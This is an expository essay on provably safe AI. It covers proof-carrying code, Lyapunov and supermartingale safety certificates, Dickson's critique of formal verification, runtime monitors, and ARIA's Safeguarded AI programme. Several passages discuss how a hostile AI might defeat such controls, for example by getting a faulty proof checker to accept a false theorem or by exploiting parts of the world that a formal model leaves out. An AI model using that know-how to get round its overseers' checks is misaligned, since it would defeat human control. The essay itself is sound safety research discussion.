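Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the stronger claim that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Checking a proof also takes little computation, so people can use an AI they don't trust. If no proof of safety exists, a hostile AGI will very likely find the weakness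 and exploit it.

Tegmark and Omohundro's design relies on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. Each program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. They would extend this to hardware. Graphics processors would not run uncertified AI, and without a proof of safety, DNA synthesizers would not make a molecule and drones would not fly. These checks would block a terrorist at every stage of an attempt to release an engineered virus.

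They expect neural networks to discover algorithms, which other AI tools would turn into ordinary code with proofs. The most powerful deployed programs would be this code rather than neural networks, whose workings are too messy to verify. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed making AGI illegal unless it comes with quantitative safety bounds.

The argument is partly true by definition, because if only a proof counts as a guarantee, only proofs can guarantee safety. The disagreement is over whether a proof would stop a capable attacker. An AI cannot prove a false theorem, but it might get a faulty checker to accept one, as happened with Lean's kernel. It could also act through something the formal model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the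 hardware. Their joint paper is more cautious than the earlier one, describing proofs as one part of a portfolio that also includes testing and interpretability.

### Lyapunov functions

A verifier cannot check every future step of a controller, so, as with the summing loop, it needs a quantity whose behaviour over a single step is enough to establish what happens in the long run. For a physical system, the classic example is a Lyapunov function.

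Suppose a heating controller tries to keep a room at a target temperature, and x is the difference from the target in degrees. In the world model, the difference halves every minute:

x′ = 0.5x,

where x′ is the value one minute later. Take V(x) = x². This function is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, and after one step it is

V(x′) = (0.5x)² = 0.25x².

V therefore falls to a quarter of its value each minute. If the room starts 8 degrees too warm, V falls from 64 to 16, then 4, then 1, and x approaches 0. The calculation also proves a safety property. A room that starts within 8 degrees of the target stays within 8 degrees, because V would have to rise above 64 for it to leave that range.

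Real rooms have doors and windows, so a better model adds a disturbance w:

x′ = 0.5x + w, with w anywhere between −1 and 1.

Now V can rise near the target, since a room at exactly the right temperature may be 1 degree off a minute later. But if x is between −2 and 2, then x′ is at most 0.5 · 2 + 1 = 2 and at least −2. A room that starts within 2 degrees of the target therefore stays within 2 degrees forever, as long as the disturbances stay within their limits. The proof doesn't depend on how likely each disturbance is.

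### Certificates for random systems

When the worst case is rare but too bad to allow any proof of safety, a certificate can instead bound the probability of harm.

Suppose a cleaning robot works d metres from the top of a staircase. In the world model, each move takes it 1 metre further away with probability 2/3 and 1 metre closer with probability 1/3. It falls if d reaches 0. Take V(d) = (1/2)^d, which meets three conditions:

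- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state. Here the only one is d = 0, where V = 1.
- V does not rise on average. From any safe position, its average after one move is 2/3 · (1/2)^(d+1) + 1/3 · (1/2)^(d−1) = (1/2)^d, which is its current value.

Whenever these conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of V. Suppose the robot stops for good once it reaches the stairs, and consider all its possible futures after some number of moves. The average of V over these futures, weighted by their probability, is at most its starting value. V is at least 1 in every future where the robot has reached the stairs, and at least 0 in the others. So if V starts at 0.01, the probability that the robot has reached the stairs is at most 1 per cent. This limit holds after any number of moves, so it also holds for the robot's whole future.

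A robot that starts 7 metres away has V = 1/128, so its chance of ever falling is at most 0.8 per cent. Mathematicians call a quantity that does not rise on average a supermartingale. To check the certificate, one only has to confirm the three conditions, which concern single states and single moves.

### Learning a certificate

For a neural network that controls a complicated machine, nobody can guess a suitable V. *Safeguarded AI*, a programme document by Ammann from May 2026, recommends neural certificates for such cases, in which V is itself a neural network learned through training.

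The training procedure samples many states and penalizes V wherever it breaks a condition, for example where its average after one step exceeds its current value. Low penalties on the samples prove nothing about the states in between, so a verifier has to check the conditions everywhere. It can do this by propagating bounds through the controller, the world model and V in turn. To bound an average, it can divide the possible disturbances into small ranges, find the highest value V can take in each, and weight these values by the ranges' probabilities. If the check fails, the verifier may return a state where a condition is false, which the training procedure adds to its samples before continuing.

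The number of state variables is the main limit on this method. A certificate, unlike a local robustness theorem, has to hold over the whole region in which the machine operates. If the verifier divides each variable's range into 100 parts, two variables give 10,000 cells and six give 10^12. Smarter splitting reduces these numbers, but published demonstrations have mostly used systems with a handful of variables, such as a pendulum or a simplified drone, while a national power grid has thousands. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of funded theory projects includes one on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic.

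### Dickson's critique

Every certificate also depends on the numbers in its world model. If the floor is more slippery than the model assumes and the robot moves away from the stairs with probability 0.6 instead of 2/3, V rises by 10 per cent per move on average. The true chance of falling when the robot starts 7 metres from the stairs is then (2/3)^7, or 5.9 per cent, more than seven times the proved limit. If both directions are equally likely, the robot is certain to fall eventually.

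Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes this dependence its central objection. Proofs are about systems of symbols, and Dickson argues that nobody can model the physical world precisely enough for proofs to give strong guarantees about it. He gives the example of NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail, but they had no proof that it would land safely. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

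Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the body together over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Even a perfect model would need data about the current state of the world. Google researchers took years to map one millionth of a human brain, and the map takes up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because the answer depends on facts about human cells. They propose to infer such facts from data and allow generously for uncertainty, but Dickson doesn't think this solves the problem.

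He also doubts that a proof about a physical system can be handed to someone else and relied on like a mathematical proof. A buyer who receives a DNA synthesizer with a valid proof still has to establish that the machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden circuits or manufacturing defects. A chatbot's user cannot inspect the computer running it. Ammann's document lists the same problem among its open challenges.

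*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a safety proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physics is revised. Dalrymple and colleagues answer this objection fairly well by pointing out that current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. The biological objection is more serious. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the proposed guarantees about DNA would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

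### Conservative models and narrow domains

A world model can be imprecise as long as it doesn't understate the risk. Suppose the robot's designers know only that the chance of moving towards the stairs is at most 0.4, and that it may change from one move to the next. The function V(d) = (2/3)^d then meets all three conditions. To keep the risk below 1 per cent, the robot now has to start 12 metres from the stairs instead of 7, which leaves it less of the room to use.

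Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people the same way. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable. The world model would instead specify a set of things a person might do, and the proof would have to cover all of them. This works only if the set is small enough, as Seshia and colleagues' example of rush-hour traffic shows.

Guarantees in narrow domains require much less modelling. One reader objected to Dickson that checking DNA does not require simulating a body, noting that Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A machine needs only a verified comparison program and secure hardware to refuse every sequence on a list, though this cannot stop unlisted pathogens. But Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays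 below a limit, and Dickson's criticism applies to that proposal.

Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI could seriously endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that the world is predictable enough to model. This is not fully convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. The AI's predictions might also be accurate without being in a form that people could audit. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them.

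### Time limits and monitoring

Uncertainty about the model can also go into the guarantee itself. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case, in which a system provably meets its specification for n steps according to the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system should then meet the specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If ε is 0.001, this gives 99 per cent for 10 steps, 90 per cent for 100 and 37 per cent for 1,000. At 1,000 steps, proving a harm limit of 10⁻⁴ within the model would add little, because errors in the model are a far bigger risk. This is one reason Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues.

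However, someone has to estimate ε from observations of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues criticize safety testing because conditions may change after the test, but their estimate of ε has the same weakness.

A runtime monitor can catch some errors in the model while the system operates. In the heated room, it can compute w = x′ − 0.5x every minute. If w is outside the range from −1 to 1, the model was wrong and the proof no longer applies. For example, if the room is 2 degrees too warm and w is 1.5, the temperature rises to 2.5 degrees above the target, outside the proved range. If real damage starts only at 3 degrees, the monitor still has time to hand control to a backup system.

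The backup needs its own guarantee, based on weaker assumptions. Switching off a self-driving car's controller on a motorway would be dangerous, so the backup must be able to bring the car to a safe stop. Monitoring also works only if it can detect a departure from the model before harm occurs. It suits temperatures and vehicles much better than a new virus, whose effects may take weeks to appear.

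With these additions, the two sides are closer than their language suggests. Dickson accepts that people may get guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods, and expects formal methods to help make cars and drones safer. Dalrymple and colleagues' time limits and monitors are designed for guarantees of about that kind. The dispute is still far from settled for threats involving biology or persuasion, and for others where the model would have to include human bodies or minds.

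### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. His 2024 thesis describes a "gatekeeper", a workflow in which AI models help experts write world models and specifications, train a controller that is easy to verify, and search for the proof. Under the plan, separate technical areas would cover the language and tools, the machine learning, and the applications. Possible first applications included balancing electricity grids and planning clinical trials.

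The plan also had a political aim. Dalrymple argued that if gatekeepers could make AI safe within 15 years, and deliver more than 5 per cent of unrestricted AI's economic value along the way, rival developers would have a reason to agree to use powerful AI only in this form.

In November 2025, ARIA stopped the selection process for the machine-learning area, which would have given £18 million to a single organization. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations. He now expected many of the capabilities he had planned to fund to arrive soon without the funding, and thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would be selected. ARIA put the £18 million into the tools instead, and widened the tools' purpose from controlling physical systems to checking software, hardware and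 the work of AI agents.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The agency had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than general-purpose chat access. That plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, a hypothesis ARIA says events have falsified. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the new thesis of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore now aims to make society more resilient to AI.

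Cybersecurity needs a much smaller world model. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for proposals defines "pure cyber" as attacks carried out only by sending bits through wires. This excludes tricking employees, tampering with suppliers and measuring a chip's physical emissions. The effects of a pure cyber attack depend on code and hardware, which people designed and can in principle describe completely. ARIA estimates that such attacks cause 30 to 40 per cent of the total cost of cyberattacks.

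The call offered £20 million, and ARIA has since backed eight projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA asks teams to work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one week for an independent team to try to break it, and one week to review the results. ARIA wants the attacks because the specification may be incomplete, the threat model may omit a real route of attack, and the trusted base may contain false assumptions.

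This change of plan is weak evidence about whether gatekeepers can work. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award before the winner could start building a gatekeeper, so the programme has not tested the full workflow on a power grid or anything similar. ARIA's stated reasons concern the speed of AI progress and the prospects for agreement, and they count against Dalrymple's political plan much more than against the mathematics. ARIA has also moved its applications to the area where Dickson's objections are weakest, so success there would not answer them.

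Ammann still wants to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. The systems she describes would combine a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for how the three behave together. Their world models would again have to include weather, machinery and people.
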